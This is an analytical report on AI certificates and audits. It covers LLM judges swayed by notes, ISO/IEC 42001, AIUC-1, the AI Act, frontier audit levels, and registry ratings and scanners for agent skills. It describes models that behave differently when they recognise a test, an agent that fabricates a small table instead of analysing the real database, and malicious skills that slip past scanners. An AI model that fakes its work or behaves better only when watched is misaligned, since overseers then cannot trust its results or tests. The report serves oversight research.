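An endorsement should also count for less once the judge has checked the work itself. In the database example, the judge's 99% confidence means odds of 99 to 1 that the work succeeded. Suppose a real expert fails 90% of bad work and wrongly fails 5% of good work, and that the expert's errors are independent of the judge's. The expert's failing verdict then divides the odds by 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, which leaves 5.5 to 1, or about 85%. Even with an expert this good, the judge should still have passed the work, but with less confidence.

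A judge that ignored every outside opinion would also miss some corrections. Sonnet 4.6 was somewhat more likely to follow true notes than false ones. True notes led it to correct 30% of the verdicts it had gotten wrong without them, while false notes led it to abandon 18% of the verdicts it had gotten right. But across the judges, only about a third of the corrections came from a better investigation, and in the rest the judge reached the right verdict without better grounds for it.

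### From answers to certificates

The labels in these experiments described an answer's author, someone's opinion of the answer, or a review of one piece of work. None of the experiments showed a judge a certificate for a whole system and asked it to score that system. Any conclusion about how an AI judge would treat "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" is therefore an inference.

The expert's note is most like a badge because it describes a third party's check. This suggests that the wording beside a badge could matter more than the badge itself. A bare logo resembles the note that contained a source's name but no claim. "Independent auditors have confirmed that this system meets all safety requirements" resembles the notes that reversed the judges' verdicts, and a supplier can write that sentence regardless of what its certificate covers.

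Certificates are favourable, however, and in four of the five sets of tasks, false notes were less effective at making judges pass bad work than at making them fail good work. Favourable notes still misled judges. In one case, an agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but made up a table of 12 and analysed that instead. Without a note, the judge queried the real data, discovered the substitution and rated the work 25% complete. After reading a note that an expert had found every requirement met, the judge made 11 tool calls instead of 30, never queried the real data and rated the work 95% complete. A certificate could do similar harm if it led a judge to skip a test that the certifier had never performed.

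## Certificates for AI companies and models

Few of the approvals that AI companies advertise involve testing a model. At the end of 2026, the main ones are ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, SOC 2 reports and AIUC-1, a newer certificate for AI agents. The European Union's AI Act will require a CE mark on some AI systems from December 2027. Six large American companies have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors.

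| | Subject | Test | Who chooses and pays the checker | What outsiders can see | How approval ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's AI management system | Audit of policies, responsibilities and controls | The company | The certificate and its scope | The certifier suspends, narrows or withdraws it |
| SOC 2 | Controls that protect customers' data | An accounting firm tests the controls | The company | A report, usually only for customers who ask | There is no certificate to revoke, but the report gets old |
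| AIUC-1 | An AI agent | Audit of code and records, plus attempts to make the agent misbehave | The company chooses and pays an auditor, and AIUC runs the technical tests | The certificate, and a report for buyers | AIUC issues the certificate, so withdrawing it is up to AIUC |
| CE mark under the AI Act | A high-risk AI system | Usually the provider's own assessment | Usually nobody; otherwise the provider | The mark and, for most stand-alone systems, an entry in an EU database | Authorities can order the system off the market |
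| White House accord | A company's safety controls | Not yet defined | The company | No deadline for any findings | There is no certificate to withdraw |

With rare exceptions, companies choose and pay their own checkers, so these schemes share the incentives that came up in the Delve affair.

### Certificates for the company

To decide whether to grant an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the certifier looks at things such as how the company assesses risks before a release and how it responds to reported problems. The certifier doesn't have to measure how often the company's chatbot gives dangerous advice.

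Companies that only use AI can get the same certificate as those that build it. *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes Revio, a firm that advises others on cybersecurity and AI risk and was an early client of one Australian certifier. Revio's head said the firm didn't want to ask clients to do something it hadn't done itself. That is a sensible reason to get certified, but the same badge on the website of a company that trains its own models would concern very different risks. The certifier also cites research in which 83% of Australians said they would be more willing to trust AI systems that had assurances such as adherence to international standards. Many of them probably don't know that this standard is about management.

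A SOC 2 report can help an AI company's customers judge whether strangers could read the prompts and files they upload, but it doesn't cover the model's answers. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that it also leaves out risks specific to agents. One of these is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions that an attacker has planted in a text it reads.

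Even on security, a SOC 2 report covers only the systems the company includes in its description. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that a developer may protect its public service well but leave its training computers or its models' weights exposed. Weights are the learnt numbers that make up a model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. At least two developers of the most advanced ("frontier") AI have already had research secrets stolen.

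SOC 2 is voluntary, but large customers made it almost compulsory by demanding it from their suppliers. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a model for AI certificates. One advantage is that adverse selection largely disappears if every supplier needs a report. But a supplier that wants a report just to close a sale has a strong incentive to look for a lenient auditor.

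### A certificate from an insurer

AIUC-1 comes closest to testing what an AI product does. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI agents, launched it in 2025. It has more than 50 controls in six areas, including safety, security, reliability and privacy. Sensiba, an accounting firm provisionally accredited as an AIUC-1 auditor, says an auditor must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and the agent is then tested with thousands of adversarial prompts (inputs designed to make it misbehave). AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter between annual audits.

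The vendor still has a lot of influence over what the auditor examines. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit and with which tools and data. The vendor can also satisfy some of the controls on safety and societal effects with documents alone. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer who sees only the certificate would not learn of a failed retest. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest retest and find out exactly which agent, model versions and tools the auditor covered.

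AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. For ISO/IEC 42001, separate organisations write the standard, accredit certifiers and issue certificates. Zack Korman, a critic whom Zeltser cites, argues that AIUC's arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money on certified agents that cause damage.

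The founders' argument is somewhat convincing. In the earlier model of a certifier's incentives, one bad approval in 50 was discovered, and careful examination paid off only if each discovery cost the certifier more than $1.25 million. An insurer should learn about more of its mistakes, because customers report losses to get compensated. If one bad agent in five led to a claim, an average payout of more than $125,000 would be enough to make careful examination worthwhile.

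However, this works only for agents whose vendors buy the insurance, and only for losses that the policy covers. An agent might mislead thousands of people slightly without anyone making a claim. AIUC also loses less from each mistake if another insurer carries part of the risk. And an insurer can make money on a risky agent by charging a higher premium, which the badge doesn't show.

The AICPA, which designed SOC 2, now offers SOC 2 examinations together with AIUC-1 certification. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a promising step. Her firm, Schellman, was the first accredited AIUC-1 auditor, so it stands to gain from the scheme's success.

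### The CE mark under the AI Act

The AI Act treats two main groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first covers systems for sensitive purposes in eight areas, including hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services such as credit. The second is AI in products that EU law already regulates for safety, such as medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the act's requirements, including those on risk management, data quality and human oversight. The provider then signs a declaration and affixes the CE mark.

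The act's 2024 text lets providers assess their own systems in seven of the eight areas, so the CE mark on a hiring tool will usually mean only that its maker has declared it compliant. In the eighth area, biometrics (including some uses of face recognition), providers may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied the relevant official European standards. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system. Notified bodies are authorised outside organisations whose numbers appear beside the CE mark. AI in regulated products follows the procedure for the product, so a medical device that already needs a notified body needs one for its AI as well.

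Few of these duties apply yet. In 2026, the EU postponed the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The deadline for AI in regulated products is August 2028, and the act is expected to take full effect that year, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Until then, the CE mark on a medical device that contains AI is evidence that the device meets the rules for medical devices, not the AI Act. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI did start on time, in August 2026. Raposo (2026), who thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes mainly gave Brussels more time.

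General-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, fall under separate rules that don't involve a CE mark. A company that builds a hiring tool on such a model must assess the tool, but the tool's mark doesn't mean anyone has approved the model for other uses.

The act deals with later changes more explicitly than most certificates do. A provider that substantially modifies a high-risk system must assess it again, unless the system learns while in use and the provider described the change in advance. National authorities can order a provider to fix, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, and a notified body can suspend or withdraw its own certificate. But if the provider did its own assessment, no outside certificate exists to withdraw, so a system that breaks the rules can keep its mark until an authority notices it.

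### The accord's auditors

On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The original text contained no dates, but the White House announced some on 3 December after a meeting with the signatories.

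By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. These controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

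The companies have agreed to hire their auditors at least a month before the standards are due. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. A company could truthfully advertise in January that it has an external safety auditor, even if the auditor has not examined anything.

Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor might check controls it helped to design, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. Two companies could then keep the same promise through audits of very different quality. Desai sells audits, so she would benefit from rules that favour established firms like hers, but the accord does have the gap she describes. Until each company says what its auditor may examine and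 publish, appointing an auditor mainly shows that the company was willing to appoint one.

### Why AI is hard to certify

Two companies can follow the same procedures and end up with models that behave very differently. A model's behaviour emerges from training rather than being written line by line, and developers discover much of it afterwards by testing. A certificate for the company's process can show that somebody looked for faults, but it is weak evidence that the model has none.

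Developers also have many models, including research versions, cheaper versions and versions adapted for particular customers. An auditor may correctly find that the flagship product is well controlled but never see an internal tool with more powers. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness". A similar mistake is to assume that a system is safe because its parts are. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm as part of an agent that breaks a task into many innocent-looking steps. Conversely, good controls around a risky model may keep the risk low.

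AI products change more often than most things that certifiers examine. The developer may replace the model, but it may also rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation), give the model a new tool or relax a filter. Any of these can alter what the product does, even if the model itself stays the same. Suppose a developer makes ten such changes a month, and each has a 1% chance of making the last test result misleading. After a year, the chance that at least one of them has done so is

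1 − 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 70%

After three months it is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. These figures are invented, but they show why AIUC's quarterly retests help but don't remove the problem.

Then there is the range of things people do with a general-purpose system. A test of a lift can cover nearly everything that the lift is supposed to do, but no test of a chatbot can. If an agent passes n independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the p for which

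(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or p ≈ 3 / n

For 3,000 prompts, p is about 0.1%, so a service with a million conversations a day could still fail 1,000 times a day. This limit holds only if the prompts are a random sample of real use. Adversarial prompts are usually harder than ordinary ones, which makes the test stricter, but attackers can invent new tricks after seeing which ones no longer work.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Papakonstantinou and colleagues write that frontier systems are increasingly able to do this, and that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, therefore considers pre-release testing insufficient on its own.

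Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes a related effect that the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported in August 2026. Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who was supposedly asking. When that person worked at an AI laboratory, the models tended to answer more cautiously, and their reasoning tended to be longer and more critical. The effects were small on average, and the study compared responses to different people rather than behaviour in tests and real use. Some older models wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person, but newer ones did not, so reading the reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to detect the problem.

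Even occasional recognition can spoil a good test. Take the strict test from earlier, which 95% of good applicants and 10% of bad ones pass. If a bad model recognises the test half of the time and then always behaves well, its chance of passing rises to

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 10% = 55%

The likelihood ratio for passing falls from 9.5 to about 1.7. The certifier might not notice, because the test would still look as strict as before.

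Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, would address this by sampling how a model behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, is less convinced, because random samples of real use don't reveal new problems before they happen. Both seem to be right, and a certifier would probably need tests as well as samples. The samples would have to come from customers' conversations, which raises privacy problems that tests with invented prompts don't.

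### The case for independent certification

Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that these difficulties call for better certification. Their paper, which the Digital Trust Council published in July 2026, starts from Akerlof's problem. Customers can't tell a company that spends heavily on safety from one that only claims to, so the careful company can't charge more. Investors have the same difficulty. In a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good.

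Publishing more information might not help. A company that documents its system's weaknesses reveals them to competitors and lawyers, a risk it does not take if it keeps quiet. A certifier can avoid this problem by examining confidential evidence and publishing only its conclusion.

The researchers rated ten existing laws, standards and tools from their documents. ISO/IEC 42001 scored "strong" for independent assurance, coverage of a system's whole life and credibility, but "none" for evidence of real-world impact and for giving the market a usable signal. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems scored "partial" on both of the last two. None of the ten scored above "partial" for impact. The ratings are judgements of what each scheme requires, so they don't measure how certified companies behave.

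The paper proposes a certificate with several tiers, awarded by a body that has no conflict of interest with the AI industry. The lowest tier would rely on records that responsible companies already keep, such as test results and incident logs. Higher tiers would require stronger evidence that the system benefits people. For a medical AI, that might mean evidence that patients' health had improved. The certifier would examine the system in use and keep monitoring it. Somebody would also periodically compare the verdicts of different certifiers, which could expose a lenient one before many applicants choose it.

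The researchers answer the objection that laws would be more legitimate than voluntary certificates by saying that legislation is slow and certificates can be useful in the meantime. They also point to Connecticut, which in June 2026 created a pilot programme for "independent verification organizations" that check AI systems against the state's safety goals. They admit that buyers who care only about price and convenience will ignore a certificate, and they want purchasing rules, insurance prices and investors' checks to take certificates into account.

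The strongest part of this proposal is its emphasis on outcomes, because a certifier that observes what happens to users has much better evidence than one that reads policies. The call for a clearer market signal is riskier, because a well-known badge also attracts bad applicants, as TRUSTe's did. Making a certificate better known before its tests are reliable could therefore make it worse.

### Graded audits of frontier companies

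*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and co-authors at many other organisations, makes a different proposal. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which are meant to make clear how much an auditor has checked.

| Level | Length of audit | What the auditor can examine | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
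| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system from outside, plus some internal information about it | Yes |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least months | One or more systems in greater depth, samples of training and testing logs, internal safety documents and staff from several departments | Expected by mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The inner workings of all models, and anything else that causes concern | No |
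| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The company's systems, computing hardware and governance as a whole, in enough detail to detect deliberate deception | No |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They say one of the first AAL-1 audits was METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Audits at the two lower levels can find honest mistakes but are less likely to find fraud, because the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides.

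A level describes the auditor's confidence, not the company's safety. In an AAL-3 audit, the auditor could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor. If companies used the levels as badges, many readers would probably take "AAL-3" to mean "safer than AAL-1", so the level should always appear with the verdict.

The proposal also addresses several weaknesses of ordinary certificates. An audit report would list the assumptions behind its conclusions. A conclusion would lapse automatically when an important assumption stopped being true, for example because the developer had given the model new tools. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and wait before taking a job at a company they had audited. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. A non-profit body, with standards approved by the government, would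 supervise the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

Most outside assessments fell far short of this at the end of 2025. Evaluators usually had the same access as ordinary customers, tested a model once, and worked under confidential contracts that let developers influence what they examined and published. Some of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations, including METR and AIUC, that would gain business if audits became common. This is a reason to be cautious about how much auditing the paper recommends, but it doesn't weaken the paper's description of how a narrow audit can mislead.

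In August 2026, AVERI reported on a pilot test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that kept AVERI's questions secret from Google and the model's weights secret from AVERI. Secrecy is an obstacle to outside testing because evaluators don't want to reveal questions that a developer could train its model on, and developers don't want to hand over their weights. As Mint Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains, Google provided a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents even its owner can't read. Both parties approved the code in advance, and the hardware confirmed that the enclave was running that code. The encrypted questions and the weights then went into the enclave, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

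This method prevents a developer from preparing its model for particular questions, and it could help an auditor prove which weights it tested. A model could still recognise that the questions came from a test. The pilot also covered only one model's answers to safety questions, far less than even an AAL-1 audit covers.

### Fears of labels without substance

Some critics support outside checks but expect companies to receive approvals that mean little. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly designed system could overlook the main causes of risk and "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Such an audit may even leave job applicants worse off, since an employer can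 point to it when somebody complains.

Others doubt that an auditor who works closely with a company can stay independent. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to verify that the companies were slowing the development of more capable models. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have about as much access as the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether this approach will create meaningful oversight.

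Chiodo told Krywko that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff would find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". They also object that Anthropic could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information from the published findings. Amodei says the company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable, but outsiders could not easily check why something was deleted.

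Satisfying all of these critics at once is hard. The evaluations of 2025 showed that an auditor who stays outside the company sees too little, and Chiodo himself says that auditors need access to people more than to documents. Rotating the evaluators, paying them from a common fund and letting a separate body read the unredacted findings would all reduce the risk of capture. The Gujarat experiment suggests that such measures can work when combined, although measuring smoke from a chimney is much easier than deciding whether a model is safe.

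### Do certified companies do better?

The arguments on both sides rest mostly on experience from other industries. Papakonstantinou and colleagues present no data on whether certified AI companies or systems cause less harm than others. Brundage and colleagues reviewed 300 recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, but only to check whether their list of risks was complete. Neither work gives a likelihood ratio for an AI certificate, or even good evidence that the ratio is above 1.

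A study like Edelman's would need lists of certificate holders, with the date and scope of each certificate, and of comparable companies or systems without certificates. Accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificates would be the easiest to study because they have a searchable database. SOC 2 reports would be harder because companies that have one don't always say so. Researchers would also have to match each certificate to a particular product and find out whether the product had changed since the certificate was issued.

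Measuring outcomes would be the hardest part. Edelman could use SiteAdvisor's automatic tests of every site, whereas incident databases depend on people reporting problems. A product with a hundred million users will appear in them more often than one with a thousand, even if it is safer. A certified company may also report more incidents because its management system requires it to record them. It would be fairer to give all the systems the same private test, through the access ordinary customers have, and to collect data on harm per user where possible.

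Such a study would need many companies. Suppose that 2.5% of uncertified systems and 5% of certified ones have a serious failure within a year, roughly the gap that Edelman found for TRUSTe. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

7.84 × (0.025 × 0.975 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 0.025² ≈ 900 systems

Edelman's comparison included 924 certified sites. The six companies in the White House accord are too few for such a comparison, so their auditors' work will have to be judged in other ways, for example by having a second team repeat some of the tests without warning.

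Even a large study would show whether the badge is a good sign, but not why. Researchers would also need the names of applicants that failed or gave up, and the test results from before and after certification, to separate the effect of who applies from the effect of the certifier's test. Certifiers have these records but little reason to publish them. A government that sets up a certification scheme, as Connecticut is doing, could require certifiers to share the records with researchers from the start.

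## Certificates for agents, tools and skills

An agent that needs help with a task can search a public registry for another agent, a tool or a skill (a package of instructions, sometimes with code). Almost anyone can publish there, and many registries show marks beside listings, such as scan results, ratings or records of outside checks. Unlike a company-level certificate, each mark applies to a single agent or package. Machines are the main readers of these marks, because an agent can fetch a rating or scan verdict as a data field and act on it before a person sees the listing.

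People could not read most of these listings because there are too many. SkillsMP, a registry of skills, indexes more than four million files, according to *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026). *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that developers had registered more than 550,000 agent identities in blockchain-based markets by October 2026.

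### Ratings in the ERC-8004 registries

ERC-8004 is a standard for agent registries on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company controls. It went live on the Ethereum network in January 2026 and defines three registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services, which can include MCP tools.
- The reputation registry stores ratings. Any account may rate an agent except those of its owner and authorised operators.
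- The validation registry is meant for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by repeating a computation. It comes closest to third-party certification.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the three networks with the most ERC-8004 registrations and ratings, and found no validation registry operating on any of them up to 13 May 2026. Until then, an agent that consulted ERC-8004 on those networks had only ratings to rely on.

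| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings without proof of payment or a link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as fake identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
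| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues looked for fake identities by tracing which account first funded each reviewer's account and flagging reviewers who shared a source. A shared source suggests coordination but doesn't prove it, since a company might pay the first fees of several independent customers. Zhang and colleagues more cautiously call the flagged groups "candidate coordinated campaigns". But the largest groups also worked through long lists of agents, repeating the same scores and tags, which independent customers would be unlikely to do.

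The number of ratings is a poor guide to the number of people behind them. BNB Smart Chain had only 76 reviewers, and about 45 flagged accounts wrote nearly all of its ratings. Flagged ratings raised the median score of agents that also had other ratings by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain, so a reader could not correct for them by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

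Even honest ratings would be hard to average. The standard lets reviewers enter almost any number, and they have used the same field for marks out of 5, marks out of 100 and revenue in dollars. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one more rating, v, changes the average to

(n × m + v) / (n + 1)

Because v can be very large, a single rating can move any average as far as the rater likes. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. Limiting ratings to 100 would help only a little, because the median agent would still need only one more top rating to reach an average of 90.

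ERC-8004's designers warn against using a plain average of ratings. They expect readers to choose whose ratings to count and specialised services to identify trustworthy reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found no established system of this kind. They recommend using a median or trimmed average, requiring evidence of a real transaction, and limiting the influence of accounts funded from the same source. A median alone would not be enough on BNB Smart Chain or Base, because it resists false ratings only while most ratings are honest.

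Zhang and colleagues' proposal limits the damage instead of repairing the score. Each agent extends limited trust to agents it has dealt with, and a payment must follow a chain of these links with enough unused trust. If honest agents have only two $10 links to a group of cheats, the cheats can take at most $20 through those links, even if they create thousands of identities that vouch for one another. In simulated attacks with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within the limit. However, an honest newcomer starts with few links and must pay to get its first one.

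### Scan labels on skills

Several registries scan skills for malicious content, but their scans miss some. In *MALSKILLS* (March 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues ran a new detector on 150,108 skills from seven registries. It flagged 620, and they confirmed by hand that 400 were malicious. Those 400 included 262 previously undisclosed cases in three registries that advertise security checks: 230 on ClawHub, 25 on Skills Directory and 7 on Skills.sh.

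These three registries had about 2.6 confirmed malicious skills per 1,000 listings, compared with about 2.2 in the other four. The checks may still have been useful, because attackers may prefer a busy registry such as ClawHub and the scanners may have blocked many other skills. A registry may also list a skill with a warning, so some of the 262 may have carried warnings. But users can't assume a registry is safer just because it advertises scanning.

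Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. The last column of the table shows the share of harmless skills that passed divided by the share of malicious skills that passed. For scanners that use a language model, the figures are for the model with the best overall result.

| Scanner | Registries that use it | Malicious skills blocked | Harmless skills blocked | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
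|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own engine | ClawHub | 7.4% | 0% | 1.1 |
| SkillSpector (NVIDIA) | ClawHub, SkillMD | 94.2% | 22.2% | 14 |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | ClawHub | 86.1% | 8.5% | 6.6 |
| skill-scanner (Cisco) | SkillMD | 95.1% | 17.8% | 17 |
| skillscan-security | None | 85.1% | 50.4% | 3.3 |
| skill-vetter | None | 93.0% | 6.3% | 13 |

A pass from ClawHub's own engine is almost no evidence that a skill is safe, although a block is strong evidence that it is malicious. SkillSpector's passes are much more informative, but most of the skills it blocks in a real registry would be harmless. Suppose that 30 of 10,000 skills are malicious, roughly the share that Wang and colleagues confirmed. At the rates in the table, SkillSpector would block 28 of them along with about 2,200 harmless skills. A skill that passed would have about a 1 in 4,500 chance of being malicious, compared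 with 1 in 333 before the scan, and 98.7% of the blocked skills would be harmless.

SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills whose reports Yang and colleagues collected. An agent that followed every warning would be unable to use nearly half the registry, but if it learnt to ignore the warnings, it would also miss the few that mattered.

Readers can't judge a scan by the scanner's name alone, because the results also depend on the model it uses. SkillSpector blocked 94.2% of malicious skills with GPT-5.4 but only 68.7% with Qwen3.6, a smaller open model. Scanners also tended to do worse on skills from real registries than on test skills written by researchers, so the table probably overstates how well they work in practice.

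Better detection alone would not remove these errors. Scanners most often raised false alarms because a skill used passwords or other private data, which a skill that logs in to a service has to do. In about three-quarters of the misses by scanners that used a language model, the scanner had detected a problem but dismissed it or rated it too mild to block the skill.

Whether a skill passes a scan depends heavily on the scanner. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of five scanners that had all examined the same 27,111 skills on Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of the skills, but 6,032 of those had only a single flag, and all five scanners flagged just 33. Across Skills.sh and ClawHub, individual scanners failed between 3.8% and 41.9% of skills.

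The researchers suspected that scanners raise false alarms because they examine a skill without the software project it belongs to. For 2,887 cases that two scanners had flagged, they used a language model to compare the skill with its project's code and documentation. Only 15 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious. This figure is probably too low, because an attacker can write documentation that matches a malicious skill. Two people also inspected 18 of the projects and judged them all harmless, but a sample that small is compatible with up to 15% being malicious.

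### Testing whether a skill helps

A harmless skill may still be useless. In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, an evaluation of 98 software-engineering skills, 92 had no significant effect on how well agents did their tasks. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (Chettupalli and Dingari, November 2026) presents an admission test for registries that want to list only skills that help.

In the test, an agent attempts each task with the skill and without it at the same time, so the task's difficulty affects both attempts equally. Reusing old results for the attempts without the skill would save money, but it would distort the comparison if the model had improved in the meantime. In a simulation of this mistake, every kind of test the researchers tried admitted at least 65% of useless skills.

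The tasks must also be new to the skill's author, who could otherwise write the answers into the skill. The registry first records a digital fingerprint of the skill. The examiner then commits to a secret number, and a public source later publishes an unpredictable random number. The two numbers determine the test variants, which are versions of the same kind of task, so the author can't prepare for them and the examiner can't pick ones that suit the skill. As a check, the researchers submitted a text containing the answers to 300 public examples. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 12 of 191 hidden variants with the text and 12 without it.

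The registry would like to stop testing as soon as the result is clear, but frequent checks give a useless skill many chances to pass by luck. In simulations by Chettupalli and Dingari, repeating an ordinary statistical test (a t-test) after every variant admitted 20% to 34.5% of useless skills instead of the intended 5%.

Their solution is to treat the test as a series of bets that the skill helps. Let D be 1 if the agent passes only with the skill, −1 if it passes only without it, and 0 if both attempts have the same result. The registry starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, after each variant, multiplies it by

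1 + λ × D / 2

where λ is the size of the bet, which the registry sets before it sees the result. If λ is 1, a win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. With a useless skill, wins and losses are equally likely, so the stake doesn't grow on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then says that the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the registry looks. The registry can therefore admit a skill as soon as the stake reaches 20 and still wrongly admit a useless one at most 5% of the time. At this bet size, eight wins without a loss are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6.

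The registry uses a second series of bets to decide when to stop testing. It rejects the skill once there is good evidence that the improvement is less than five percentage points, or after 600 variants at the latest.

### Trying again until the skill passes

The 5% limit applies to one examination, but an author whose skill fails can make a small edit and submit it again. In the simulations, a useless skill had a 12.7% chance of passing within five attempts and a 42.4% chance within 20. The latter figure corresponds to a chance of only about 2.7% on each attempt:

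1 − (1 − 0.027)²⁰ ≈ 42%

An applicant who tries one certifier after another has the same advantage. Here, however, a single registry sees all the attempts, so it can spread one 5% error budget over them. Chettupalli and Dingari allow attempt number k a chance of error of

5% × k^(−1.6) / 2.286

The constant 2.286 makes the allowances for all possible attempts add up to 5%. With a smaller allowance, the stake must grow larger before the registry admits the skill.

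| Attempt | Allowed chance of error | Stake needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.19% | 46 |
| 2 | 0.72% | 139 |
| 3 | 0.38% | 265 |
| 10 | 0.055% | 1,820 |

With this budget, a useless skill submitted 20 times passed in 2.4% of simulations. More attempts could never raise its chance of passing above 5%.

This protection makes tests longer for honest authors. For the median helpful skill in the data, the budget adds about 14 variants to a first attempt, and a tenth attempt takes about 61 more than a first. An author who needs three attempts on average has to test about 35 extra variants. Chettupalli and Dingari prove that no gate of this type, with rules fixed before the first attempt, could bring that figure much below 31.

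A registry that tests many skills also needs a limit on mistakes across its whole library. In a simulated library where 94% of skills were useless, 35% of the skills that passed separate tests at the 5% level were useless. A library-wide limit, which sets a separate error allowance for each new examination, reduced this share to zero. After the first 50 or so examinations, that limit is almost always stricter than the resubmission budget, so the budget adds almost no extra burden for honest authors.

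The budget works only if the registry recognises a resubmission. Chettupalli and Dingari suggest linking attempts by the author's digital key, the type of task and the similarity of the skills. An author who returns under a new identity with a rewritten skill could get the full first allowance again, and judging by the ERC-8004 figures, new identities seem easy to create wherever nobody checks them.

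### A record that anyone can recompute

The registry publishes the rules, the commitments and transcripts of both sets of attempts. Anyone can regrade the answers, recalculate the stake and confirm that the decision follows. For a test with 600 variants, this takes about a twentieth of a second on a laptop. When the researchers changed one recorded grade, verification failed.

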